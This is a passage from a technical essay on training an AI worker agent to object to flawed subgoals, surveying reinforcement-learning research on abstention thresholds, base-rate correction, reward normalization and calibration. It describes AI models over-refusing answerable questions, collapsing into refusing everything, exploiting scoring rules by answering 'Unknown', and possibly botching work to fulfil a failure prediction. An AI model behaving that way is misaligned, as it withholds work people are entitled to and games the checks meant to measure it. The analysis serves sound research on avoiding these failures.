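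A 1% mix may have done so little because the models trained on too few unanswerable problems to learn to recognise them. Alternatively, the models may have recognised some of them but correctly learned that refusing was rarely rewarded. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because changing the mix changed both the number of unanswerable problems and how often refusing was rewarded. More examples would fix the first problem, but the second would need a different reward.

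### Newer models and other tasks

These four models are far behind today's best, and the exact percentages probably apply only to them. Later experiments support the general pattern, with exceptions.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, applied the same training method to two newer Qwen models and to Llama-3.1-8B. Training on answerable problems alone raised Qwen3-8B's refusal score on UMWP slightly, from 72.6 to 74.1, whereas the 2025 study had found a fall. Adding unanswerable problems raised it to 95.2. On a broader score that gives the most credit for asking for the missing fact, answer-only training lowered the model's result from 33.5 to 8.8 but raised Llama's from 12.4 to 24.7. The evidence is therefore stronger for the benefit of including unanswerable problems than for the claim that ordinary training always makes models less cautious.

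Tong and colleagues also varied the share of training problems missing a premise for their own method, which rewards asking for the missing fact more than refusing. With shares of 10%, 30% and 50%, the broader score on their benchmark was 28, 44 and 53, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 92%, 90% and 82%. They chose 30% as a compromise.

The clearest sign of needless refusal comes from a search agent. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, varying the share of unanswerable questions in the training set. They then tested each version on three ordinary question-answering benchmarks.

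| Unanswerable share in training | Refusals, RL from scratch | Accuracy, RL from scratch | Refusals, RL after a supervised start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% |

Without a supervised start, the agent refused questions as if many were unanswerable, even on tests where few or none were. Many of these refusals avoided wrong answers, but the fall in accuracy shows that the agent also refused a good number of questions it could have answered correctly.

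The last column shows that the mix can also have almost no effect. For the supervised start, Zhang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. None of those searches included a refusal, and the resulting model never refused. RL can reward only behavior that the model produces, so training on unanswerable questions would then have had little effect. This may also explain why Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed a larger mix, though neither group tested this. A developer should check that the worker raises at least a few objections before RL begins and, if it doesn't, first show it some examples of justified objections.

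No single share has worked best across tasks. *Omni-Persona* (2026) reports that a small model for text, images and sound correctly abstained 0.6% of the time when trained without unanswerable examples, and 63.0% of the time when trained on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable ones. But the equal mix also made the model recognise fewer of the things it should have known, and a smaller share of unanswerable examples gave a better balance. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) tested every even percentage from 10% to 30% on a banking assistant trained by imitation. The best was 22%, and above 26% the assistant missed many questions it had the documents to answer. The best share depends on the reward, the model and how obvious the defects are, so a developer can't simply copy any of these figures.

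### Correcting for a different base rate

If the worker can state how likely a flaw is, a developer can correct its estimate after training. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a flaw are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. The evidence in the billing code means the same thing wherever the worker finds it, so only the prior odds need replacing:

$$\frac{p_{\text{use}}}{1-p_{\text{use}}}=\frac{p_{\text{train}}}{1-p_{\text{train}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{use}}/(1-\pi_{\text{use}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}$$

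Here $p_{\text{train}}$ is the worker's estimate, $p_{\text{use}}$ is the corrected estimate, and the two values of $\pi$ are the base rates in training and in use.

Suppose a worker was trained on 50% flawed subgoals, but only 5% of this planner's subgoals are flawed. If the worker reports a 90% chance that billing still reads the old table, its odds are 9 to 1. The prior odds of a flaw were 1 to 1 in training and are 1 to 19 in use, so the corrected odds are 9 to 19, or a probability of about 32%.

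The worker should still object, because 32% is far above the 3.3% threshold for the migration. If the two errors did equal harm, the threshold would be 50% and the correction would reverse the decision.

Moving the threshold is often easier than correcting every estimate. If we invert the formula, a true probability of 3.3% corresponds to a reported probability of about 40%, so the developer can leave the worker's estimates alone and pass on an objection only when the reported probability is above 40%. For a second planner with a different record, the developer could use the same worker but would need a different cut-off.

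The correction assumes that flaws in training look like flaws in use and differ only in frequency. Planted flaws may break this assumption. If every planted billing query is easy to see and the real ones are buried under several layers of code, the worker's estimates for the real ones will be too low, and the correction will lower them further.

Correcting the figure also requires knowing the base rate in use. If 2% of the planner's subgoals are flawed, a reported 90% becomes about 16%, and if 10% are flawed, it becomes 50%. Both are above the 3.3% threshold for this migration, so the uncertainty wouldn't matter here. It would matter for a subgoal that is easy to undo, where the threshold might be 33%.

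### Enough flaws and the right threshold

A worker trained on a realistic mix of flawed and sound subgoals learns the right threshold for objecting, but it sees few flaws to learn from. At a 5% base rate, a batch of 256 subgoals contains about 13 flawed ones, and the worker may comply with all of them. Training on an even mix gives it ten times as many chances to learn what a flaw looks like, but it also learns to expect flawed subgoals from planners far more often than it should.

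Reweighting separates the two. The developer trains on many flawed subgoals but makes each one count for less, so that flawed and sound subgoals have the same total influence as they would in use. The weights are

$$w_{\text{flawed}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{use}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}},\qquad w_{\text{sound}}=\frac{1-\pi_{\text{use}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}$$

If 50% of subgoals are flawed in training but only 5% are in real use, each flawed subgoal in training gets a weight of 0.1 and each sound one a weight of 1.9. With these weights, the worker does best by objecting at the threshold that suits real use, and it still sees a wide variety of flaws. But it learns less from each flaw, so training may take longer.

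The developer has to apply the weights after normalizing the rewards. Zhang and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of RL in which a model attempts each task several times. GRPO normalizes the reward for each attempt by subtracting the task's average reward, then dividing by the spread of the task's rewards. Multiplying all the rewards for a flawed subgoal by 0.1 before this step also shrinks their spread to a tenth, so the division cancels the weight almost exactly.

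Another option is to tell the worker what share of its subgoals are flawed. Training could include batches with 2%, 10% and 50% flawed subgoals, each with the true share stated in the prompt, so that the worker learns to adjust to it. In use, the prompt would give the planner's actual record. None of the experiments described here tried this, and the nearest evidence isn't encouraging. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) examines whether open models follow a scoring rule stated in the prompt. Under a rule with a 75% threshold, four models' decisions scored between 0.53 and 0.69, while applying the threshold to each model's own estimate of whether its answer was right scored between 0.76 and 0.78. The models' estimates were useful, but the models applied the rule poorly. They had not been trained on varying rules as proposed here, so training might help, but a developer should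 check that the objection rate changes with the stated share.

The comparison also supports setting the threshold outside the worker, as the base-rate correction does. If the worker gives no probability, the developer can run it several times on the same subgoal and count how often it objects. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* recommends something similar for abstention, where the model's own vote decides whether it abstains and a labelled sample is used to set the cut-off. For objections, the sample should come from the planner's real subgoals so that the cut-off reflects the true base rate. Running the worker eight times takes eight times the compute, which is probably worthwhile for deleting a table and wasteful for renaming a variable.

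To choose between two training mixes, a developer should first adjust the workers trained on them to object equally often. Otherwise the worker trained on more flawed subgoals will seem better at finding flaws just because it objects more. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) similarly compares abstention methods at the same share of questions answered. The better mix is the one whose worker catches more flaws at the same objection rate, and the developer can set the objection threshold afterwards.

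### When caution fails to carry over

These corrections all assume that the worker behaves the same in use as in training, apart from the base rate. Two experiments show how this assumption can fail.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse unanswerable questions, including some from Song and colleagues' dataset. In one test, only half the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

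Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had associated refusing with the instruction, and they advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt. Their result doesn't explain why the model learned nothing from the half of the training set without the instruction. The model may never have tried refusing on those prompts, so it never earned a reward for it, much like the search agent after its supervised start.

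Song and colleagues added their instruction to every question, so the high refusal rates they report may also depend on it. A worker could similarly learn to object only when its prompt includes permission to do so. The planner's software should therefore put the same permission in the worker's prompt as in training, and a developer should test how the worker behaves without it.

The other failure had a different cause. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents on simulated shoppers who stated everything clearly. They then replaced some sentences in the shoppers' replies with a marker for inaudible speech. When the marker replaced a shopper's "yes", an untrained 4-billion-parameter agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18%. After training, the agent went ahead 78% of the time.

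All the instructions were still in place in this case. Bao and colleagues attribute the change to the reward, which checked only whether the shop's database ended up in the right state, so an agent that skipped the confirmation scored as well as one that waited for it.

The training mix probably contributed. If cooperative shoppers nearly always confirm, an agent can safely assume the answer is yes. If shoppers had sometimes said no, that assumption would have lowered the agent's reward, even with the same reward function, because carrying out an unwanted order would leave the database in the wrong state. This is an inference, since Bao and colleagues didn't train agents on shoppers who changed their minds. Similarly, a worker that never sees a flawed subgoal is never rewarded for objecting.

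Bao and colleagues trained agents with part of the shoppers' replies hidden, but this did not solve the problem. On the retail tasks, when each sentence had a 40% chance of being hidden, the agent trained on full replies succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the agent trained under the same 40% loss. When replies were fully visible, the rates were 53.9% and 47.1%. A shopper whose "yes" is hidden has still agreed, so hiding replies makes training harder without giving the agent a reason to wait for confirmation.

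Encouraging agents to ask more questions also did little. On a set of booking tasks, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask five times as often after a hidden sentence, but their success rate hardly changed. The researchers then replayed 150 conversations from the point where a useful detail seemed to have gone missing. Asking once at that point recovered 41% of the gain from restoring the reply, but only 25% in the 105 cases where a later check confirmed that a required booking detail was missing. Asking after every hidden sentence recovered only 12%.

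For a worker, the equivalent of hiding replies would be making subgoals vaguer without making more of them wrong. The training set needs migrations that would break billing and similar ones that wouldn't, and the reward needs to depend on which kind the worker was given.

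## Turning the threshold into a reward that trains stably

The simplest reward of this kind gives the worker 1 point for complying with a sound subgoal, subtracts λ points for complying with a flawed one, and gives 0 for an objection. The migration rubric already fits this pattern. It scores the first two outcomes 0 and −30, and a specific objection −1. Adding 1 to each score gives +1, −29 and 0 without changing which action is best.

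Suppose the worker thinks the subgoal is sound with probability $s$. Complying then earns $s-\lambda(1-s)$ on average and objecting earns nothing, so the worker should comply when

$$s>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

For the migration, λ is 29, so the worker should object when it thinks the chance of a flaw in the subgoal is above 3.3%. A λ of 2 raises that threshold to 33%, which suits a deletion that a backup can easily undo.

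The formula gives the best policy, but training may not find it. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from question answering, where a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering is like complying with a subgoal, and abstaining is like objecting to it. The analogy is imperfect because a model can get better at answering a question, but a flawed subgoal stays flawed however well the worker carries it out.

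### Raising the penalty

Telling a model about the penalty does little. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong.

The researchers then put the penalty into the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy. They trained a separate model for each value of λ.

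| λ | Confidence needed to answer | Abstentions on easy puzzles | Abstentions on hard puzzles | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | almost none | almost none | about 15% |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 50%, 67% and 83% | 5–10% | 60–95% | under 2% |
| 10 | 91% | about 10% | over 95% | under 1% |
| 20 | 95% | all | all | none |

Models trained with a penalty λ of up to 10 did roughly what the rule intends. The model trained with a λ of 20 abstained on every puzzle, which earns exactly 0, even though a much better policy was available. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the model trained with a λ of 10 under the penalty of 20, it averaged 0.559 points per puzzle.

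The model trained with a λ of 10 nearly did the same. Around step 80, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 that rate had fallen to about 10%. On competition mathematics, a larger model trained with the same penalty abstained on only 34% of problems, and its wrong answers fell to 2.75%, from 11.4% with no penalty. The researchers didn't try a λ of 20 on the mathematics problems.

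The migration needs a λ of 29, which is harsher than the penalty that failed. A developer could train with a milder penalty, since the model trained at 10 did better under a penalty of 20 than the model trained at 20. The worker would then object too rarely for this migration, but if it also gave a probability, the developer could correct this when using it.

### A small change with a large effect

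The worker's behaviour may also depend much less on λ than the formula implies. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* held the rewards for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns $r$, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above $(1+r)/2$. Raising $r$ from −1 to −0.9 therefore moves the threshold from 0 to 5%, which should remove only the guesses least likely to be right.

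Instead, the share of questions answered dropped abruptly on all three sets of factual questions. Increasing the reward further had little effect, and sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. The table shows the main results for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Answered, TriviaQA | Answered, Natural Questions | Answered, PopQA |
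|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 73.9% | 51.7% | 19.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 72.7% | 50.6% | 19.7% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 72.7% | 47.0% | 23.2% |

The likely cause is how GRPO, the algorithm the researchers used for training, normalizes rewards. It subtracts the average reward for a group of attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training favours that attempt. Suppose four of five attempts are wrong and earn −1, and the fifth abstains. If abstaining earns −0.9, the average is −0.98 and the spread is 0.04, so the abstention gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5. If abstaining earns 0, the spread is ten times larger, but the advantages are the same. They would be the same for any abstention reward above −1, however small the gap.

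He and colleagues prove this for any group with two different reward values. If a share $\rho$ of the attempts earns the higher reward, the advantages are

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}\quad\text{and}\quad-\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

and the rewards themselves have dropped out. Only groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention keep any information about the size of the penalty. These were rare in their training runs and became rarer.

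The problem should be worse for objections, an inference that follows directly from the formula. Each training subgoal is either sound or flawed, so every attempt that complies with it earns the same reward. A group therefore never contains more than two reward values, and λ has no effect. A sound subgoal pushes the worker towards compliance exactly as hard as a flawed one pushes it away, so the worker learns to object when a flaw is more likely than not, whether the developer set λ to 2 or to 29. In the migration, it would delete the old table despite a 40% risk of breaking billing.

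He and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the average without dividing by the spread. They wanted a single model that would follow whatever confidence threshold the prompt stated. With the division, the model abstained equally often at every threshold. Without it, raising the stated threshold from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%, and the model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

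But without the division, the largest penalties can dominate training. A worker that handles both irreversible deletions and harmless renames would learn mostly from the deletions. Multiplying all three rewards for a subgoal by the same number leaves its threshold unchanged, so the migration could use +1/30, −29/30 and 0. He and colleagues found that scaling down the harsh penalties this much from the start of training kept the model from learning to distinguish the thresholds, so they began with the full penalties and scaled them down gradually.

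Another approach is to keep the division and adjust afterwards. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rewards abstention more on questions that the model usually gets wrong. Changing the reward directly also raised the group's average, which weakened the signal from the few correct answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points. *TIAR* instead adds the bonus to each abstention's advantage after normalizing. The drop was small and came from a single training run, but the same order of steps would preserve a penalty for silent compliance.

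### How a worker could learn to object to everything

Even without the division, a harsh penalty can make a model stop answering altogether. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain this with a simple model of the decision. In terms of the worker, let $v$ be an internal score for compliance, which training can raise or lower. The worker complies with probability

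$$\sigma(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

This probability changes with $v$ at the rate $\sigma'(v)=\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$. The rate is 0.25 when the worker complies half the time, about 0.01 when it complies 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it complies 0.01% of the time. The reward's gradient with respect to $v$ contains this factor, so a worker that almost never complies learns almost nothing from the reward.

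Developers usually add a second force, the KL penalty, which charges a model for moving away from its starting behaviour. One might expect it to pull the worker back. But Che and colleagues show that its pull contains the same factor. The total push on $v$ is

$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[(1+\lambda)s-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\big]$$

where $v_0$ is the starting score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The part in brackets before the last term is the average reward for complying. As compliance disappears, $\sigma'(v)$ shrinks towards zero and both forces fade together.

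The KL penalty also has a maximum. For a worker that initially complies 88% of the time, the penalty for always objecting is only 2.12β, or about 0.1 points at the top of the range of β that Che and colleagues consider typical. In the migration, where 5% of subgoals are flawed, this worker would initially lose 0.44 points per subgoal, so always objecting is an improvement even after the penalty. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would make the penalty grow without limit as compliance approached zero, but this is not the usual practice.

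The collapse requires three conditions, and in the cases Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one prevents it:

1. Complying with everything loses points on average across the training set.
2. Decisions about different subgoals depend on shared parameters and on an internal signal with a limited range.
3. The worker chooses between complying and objecting during training.

A language model uses the same parameters for every subgoal, so heavy losses on flawed subgoals can make it less likely to comply with good ones too. If every subgoal had its own $v$, those losses would lower only the flawed subgoals' scores. Che and colleagues prove that training would then approach Chow's rule as the KL penalty weakens.

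The damage is easy to miss because the reward improves. A worker that starts out losing 0.44 points per subgoal and learns to object to everything raises its average to 0. Under the theory, the remaining loss should shrink roughly in inverse proportion to training time, which looks like ordinary progress on a graph. To catch the damage, a developer needs to track how often the worker complies with subgoals known to be sound.

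Dividing by the spread also distorts training in question answering. With a λ of 4.5, a model should answer only when it is more than 82% sure. Once answers are so rare that a group of $G$ attempts contains at most one, that answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong. The effective penalty falls from 4.5 to 1, which lowers the threshold from 82% to 50%. For questions where the model's confidence is between those thresholds, training lowers the answer rate when answers are common and raises it when they are rare. The rate settles near one answer per group, so it depends on the group size the developer chose.

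### The collapse in language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on short factual questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They mixed questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, so that answering every question lost points. The model had to begin with one of two words, one meaning "answer" and the other "refuse", so the researchers could read off the exact probability of answering. They did not divide the rewards by their spread.

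In all three runs, the median probability of answering 500 held-out questions that the model could usually answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

In a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from the difficult questions and kept everything else the same. The median stayed at 1.000, which shows that losses on the difficult questions had stopped the model from answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed run, the reward had no effect on the model's updates and the KL penalty had almost none.

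The 7-billion-parameter version collapsed too, even though it began by answering only about half of the questions it knew. It stayed collapsed for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. By the end, the median probability had returned to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so many questions stayed unanswered. This was a single run. The temporary abstention in the logic puzzles looks similar, though Mohamadi and colleagues didn't measure the forces behind it.

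These results make collapse a real risk but not a certainty. Che and colleagues deliberately built training sets that met their first condition, and both models came from one family. They point out that earlier successes with this kind of reward used a λ of 1, where replacing the penalty with 1 changes nothing. They also did not test free-text refusals. A worker usually objects in free text after reading some code, and there is no fixed point at which it must choose one of two words.

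Their first condition still gives a quick check on a planned reward. If the theory also applies to objections, which is an inference, collapse is possible only when complying with every subgoal would lose points. The table shows the average score for always complying.

| λ | Objection threshold | 5% of subgoals flawed | 50% of subgoals flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 33% | +0.85 | −0.5 |
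| 19 | 5% | 0 | −9 |
| 29 | 3.3% | −0.5 | −14 |

At a 5% base rate, complying with everything loses points only if λ exceeds 19, but on an even mix the threshold drops to 1. A developer who plants many flaws to give the worker more practice could therefore cause a collapse with a mild penalty. The reweighting described earlier would restore the threshold of 19, which makes a λ of 2 safe by this test. It would not help the migration, where the penalty is harsh enough that complying with everything loses points even at the realistic base rate.

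### When objections become too rare to learn from

The factor $\sigma'(v)$ is also close to zero when the worker nearly always complies. Suppose a worker objects once in 1,000 attempts, regardless of the subgoal, and makes a group of eight attempts at each one. About 0.8% of groups will contain an objection. In the rest, all eight attempts earn the same reward, so none is better than average and the worker learns nothing about objecting.

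With 13 flawed subgoals in a batch of 256, the worker would object to a flawed one about once every ten batches and to a sound one about twice per batch. If training divides by the spread, each objection counts equally, so the worker mostly learns that objecting is a mistake and objects even less. Without the division, a λ of 29 makes the rare justified objections outweigh the unjustified ones on average, but the signal is very noisy.

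The KL penalty doesn't help here, because it keeps the worker close to its starting behaviour, which is almost constant compliance. Discarding the uninformative groups and sampling more, as some training methods do, isn't enough either. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected learning per attempt unchanged, so the developer just has to run more attempts. The worker needs to already object sometimes when training begins, as the search agent that never refused also showed.

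### Asking for a probability instead

Che and colleagues propose training the model without the option to abstain. It must answer every question and report how confident it is. The developer applies a threshold only when the model is in use, withholding answers whose reported confidence falls below it.

A worker trained this way would state the probability of a flaw in each subgoal before starting it. During training, it would then carry out the subgoal on a disposable copy of the system, whatever probability it gave. After training, software would stop the worker and send the planner an objection whenever the probability was above the threshold. The worker would also have to write down its reason, which the planner would receive along with the probability.

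The stated probability needs to be rewarded with a proper scoring rule, under which a worker maximizes its expected reward by reporting the probability it believes. The Brier score, a common choice, deducts the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a flawed subgoal and 0 for a sound one. If the chance of a flaw is 20%, a worker that reports 20% loses 0.16 on average. It would lose 0.20 by reporting 0% and 0.25 by reporting 50%. The log score, another proper scoring rule, gives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability the worker assigned to the actual outcome.

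Under the Brier score, the gradient on the reported probability $c$ is $2(p-c)$, where $p$ is the true probability, so it is zero only when the report is correct. A worker that reports a 99% chance of a flaw for every subgoal still gets a strong gradient towards the true probability, whereas a worker that has learned to always object gets almost none.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%, on the same mix of questions that caused the collapse. The reported confidence also became more accurate. The 7-billion-parameter model ended up answering 98% of questions with 94% accuracy. However, the researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity with a small trained classifier, called a probe, and didn't test confidence that the model states in words.

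That difference could matter for a threshold as low as 3.3%. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model trained to state its confidence used only one decimal place, such as 0.8 or 0.9. A worker that did the same could report a flaw probability of 0% or 10% but nothing in between, so the developer could not set the threshold at 3.3%. A probe avoids this problem. Counting how often the worker objects over repeated runs also avoids it, but telling 3% from 5% would take hundreds of runs.

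Applying the threshold afterwards also helps when the labels contain errors. A worker trained with a proper scoring rule learns to report the probability that the grader will call the subgoal flawed. If the grader wrongly flags 3% of sound subgoals, the worker will report about 3% for subgoals that are certainly sound. The developer can measure this error rate and raise the threshold to match. If the worker were instead rewarded for objecting, a slightly higher error rate would make constant objection the best policy.

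### Why honest probabilities need a second reward

Using a proper scoring rule as the only reward can badly damage a model. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions and state their confidence under different rewards. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems and on a reading task with some of the sources removed.

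| Reward | BigMath, easy | DeepMath, easy | Reading task, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 95.4% | 53.1% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Log score only | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answers plus Brier score | 95.3% | 51.1% | 20.3% |
| Correct answers plus double Brier score | 95.3% | 0% | 9.6% |

When the reward was the Brier or log score alone, the models stopped attempting to answer. A typical response was "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The researchers counted this as wrong, so the stated confidence was perfectly accurate and earned the maximum score.

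A model that has a chance $q$ of being right and says so honestly loses $q(1-q)$ on average under the Brier score. At a 30% chance, that is 0.21. A model that is certain to be wrong, and says so, loses nothing. If a correct answer also earns 1 point and the Brier score has weight $k$, the average reward becomes

$$q-kq(1-q)$$

When $k$ is 1, this equals $q^2$, so the expected reward always rises with the chance of being right. When $k$ is 2, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12, so giving up is better again. This matches the reading task, where the double Brier score lowered accuracy most on the hard questions.

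These failures therefore don't contradict the repair proposed by Che and colleagues, who reach the same conclusion and include a reward for correct answers. They recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score, and they gave it twice the weight. With equal weights, a model that is never right gains almost nothing from a slight improvement. But Tan and colleagues found that equal weights worked well enough in practice.

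For objections, the danger depends on what the worker is predicting. If it predicts whether a subgoal is flawed, it can't make its prediction come true, because the developer decides that before the worker sees the subgoal. But if the developer asks how likely the work is to succeed, the worker can botch the migration and correctly predict failure. The developer should therefore ask how likely the subgoal is to be flawed. The worker also needs a separate reward for carrying out sound subgoals well, because a score for predictions gives it no reason to do good work.

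The Brier score also penalizes underreporting too weakly when flaws are rare. If the true chance of a flaw is 5%, reporting 1% adds only 0.0016 to a worker's average loss compared with reporting honestly. But 5% is above the 3.3% threshold for objecting and 1% is below it, so the worker would stay silent and billing could break. Under the log score, the same error adds about 0.04, roughly 26 times as much.

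Tan and colleagues show how to choose the emphasis. They build proper scoring rules by averaging the +1/−λ/0 rule over many values of λ, treating the model as answering whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold for that λ. A developer could give extra weight to thresholds around 3.3%, but some weight has to remain elsewhere, because Che and colleagues found in simulations that a score with a flat region brings back the missing-signal problem. Extra emphasis on high confidence can also hurt accuracy. One rule that Tan and colleagues tested behaves like the log score at high confidence, and accuracy with it was 33% on the easier DeepMath problems, compared with 51% for the ordinary Brier combination.

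### Does a separate threshold work better?

Experiments that compare a separate threshold with a trained decision give mixed results. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* supports the separate threshold. The researchers trained three models only to answer correctly, then used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. At the same share of questions answered, this method had a lower error rate than training with a reward for abstention in 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The study also found that training for accuracy sometimes made a model's own confidence signals less informative, so a developer should fit the probe after training.

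*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. Changes to the abstention training gave no consistent benefit. On TriviaQA, using a separate model to judge each answer, instead of the original model's own confidence, raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. But on a second set of questions, with the settings still fitted to TriviaQA, the separate model scored worse than never answering. A developer therefore can't assume that a threshold chosen on one planner's subgoals will suit another's.

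Two of the studies above favour training the decision directly, at least in part. Mohamadi and colleagues found that their method scored higher on mathematics than stated confidence with a threshold whenever wrong answers carried a penalty. In the study by He and colleagues, stated confidence scored higher with a 4-billion-parameter model and lower with a 30-billion-parameter one. Neither result involved a penalty as harsh as the migration's. For a λ of 29, the separate threshold seems safer, mainly because a developer can change it without retraining the worker.

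### When the worker can check for the problem

Training works much better when the need to speak up is visible. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, trained a shopping assistant to work out which item a customer meant. At each turn it could name an item or ask about a feature such as brand or price. It earned 1 point for naming the right item, lost 1 for naming the wrong one, and lost 0.1 for each question.

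Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked a question in 51.9% of the clear cases and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Its F1 score for asking, which combines precision and hit rate and has a maximum of 1, was 0.218. After it was trained to imitate an ideal questioner that knew which item the customer meant, it asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, for a score of 1.000. Training on 150 conversations was enough to reach 0.978.

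The task made this possible because the prompt listed every item the customer might mean. The list had one item for a clear request and several for an ambiguous one, so the model only had to detect whether there was more than one item. Deciding when to stop asking was harder. In conversations that needed three or more questions, the imitating model asked the right number 67% of the time.

Further training with RL often made this worse. With GRPO, the figure fell to 35%, and in one of five runs the model largely stopped asking second questions. The researchers' own method reached 83%. It left the language model unchanged and trained a small separate component to choose between asking and answering. Before RL began, they tried both actions at every point in 150 conversations and recorded the reward for each. If a developer likewise tried an objection on every subgoal, objections would not become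 too rare to learn from.

A developer could also make flaws easier to see. Before the worker decides about the migration, a program could search the code and the query logs and list every job that still reads the old table. The worker would only have to check whether the list was empty, which it could probably learn to do from few examples. But if the logs cover only the past week, the list will omit a billing job that runs at the end of the month, and a worker trained to trust the list will delete the table.

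## Correcting one error without causing the other

If a worker accepts too many flawed subgoals in testing, a developer can lower its threshold for objecting, so that it objects more readily to everything, or improve its discrimination, so that it better tells flawed subgoals from sound ones. The two changes can look the same on a test that contains only flawed subgoals.

Suppose a worker objects only when a flaw is more likely than not. Out of 1,000 database migrations, 50 of them flawed, it catches 6 flaws and raises 3 spurious objections. The table shows two corrections that each raise its hit rate to 85%. The last two columns give the average loss per migration when a billing failure takes 300 minutes to repair, and when a backup cuts the repair time to 30 minutes.

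| | Flaws caught (of 50) | Spurious objections (of 950) | d′ | Loss, 300-minute failure | Loss, 30-minute failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 13.4 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Lower threshold | 42 | 304 | 1.5 | 5.7 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| Better discrimination | 42 | 3 | 3.7 | 2.7 minutes | 0.7 minutes |

Lowering the threshold for objecting helps when the table has no backup, but leaves the planner worse off than before when there is one. Improving the worker's ability to tell which subgoals warrant an objection helps in both cases.

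To tell the repairs apart, a developer has to test sound subgoals too. If $H$ is the hit rate and $A$ is the false-alarm rate, then

$$d'=z(H)-z(A)$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A repair that raises both rates and leaves d′ where it was has only moved the threshold.

A single accuracy figure can't show which kind of error a model tends to make. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on a test of when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini scored almost the same, 65% and 64%, but they needed opposite corrections because Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples.

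### What arguments with users have to do with subgoals

Most of the evidence on such corrections concerns sycophancy, which training encourages because people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. In a typical test, a model answers a factual question, a simulated user disputes it, and researchers record whether the model changes its answer.

Silent compliance is only loosely similar, because a subgoal is an instruction rather than a factual claim and the worker has not yet committed to an answer. The similarity is closer once the worker has objected. The planner might reply "I'm sure, go ahead", or it might explain that billing moved to the new table last week and point to the code change. The worker should treat insistence alone as weak evidence that the deletion is safe, and the explanation as strong evidence. If it gives in to both replies, it accepts too much, but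 if it resists both, it will keep objecting after the planner has settled the matter.

### Remedies that mostly move the threshold

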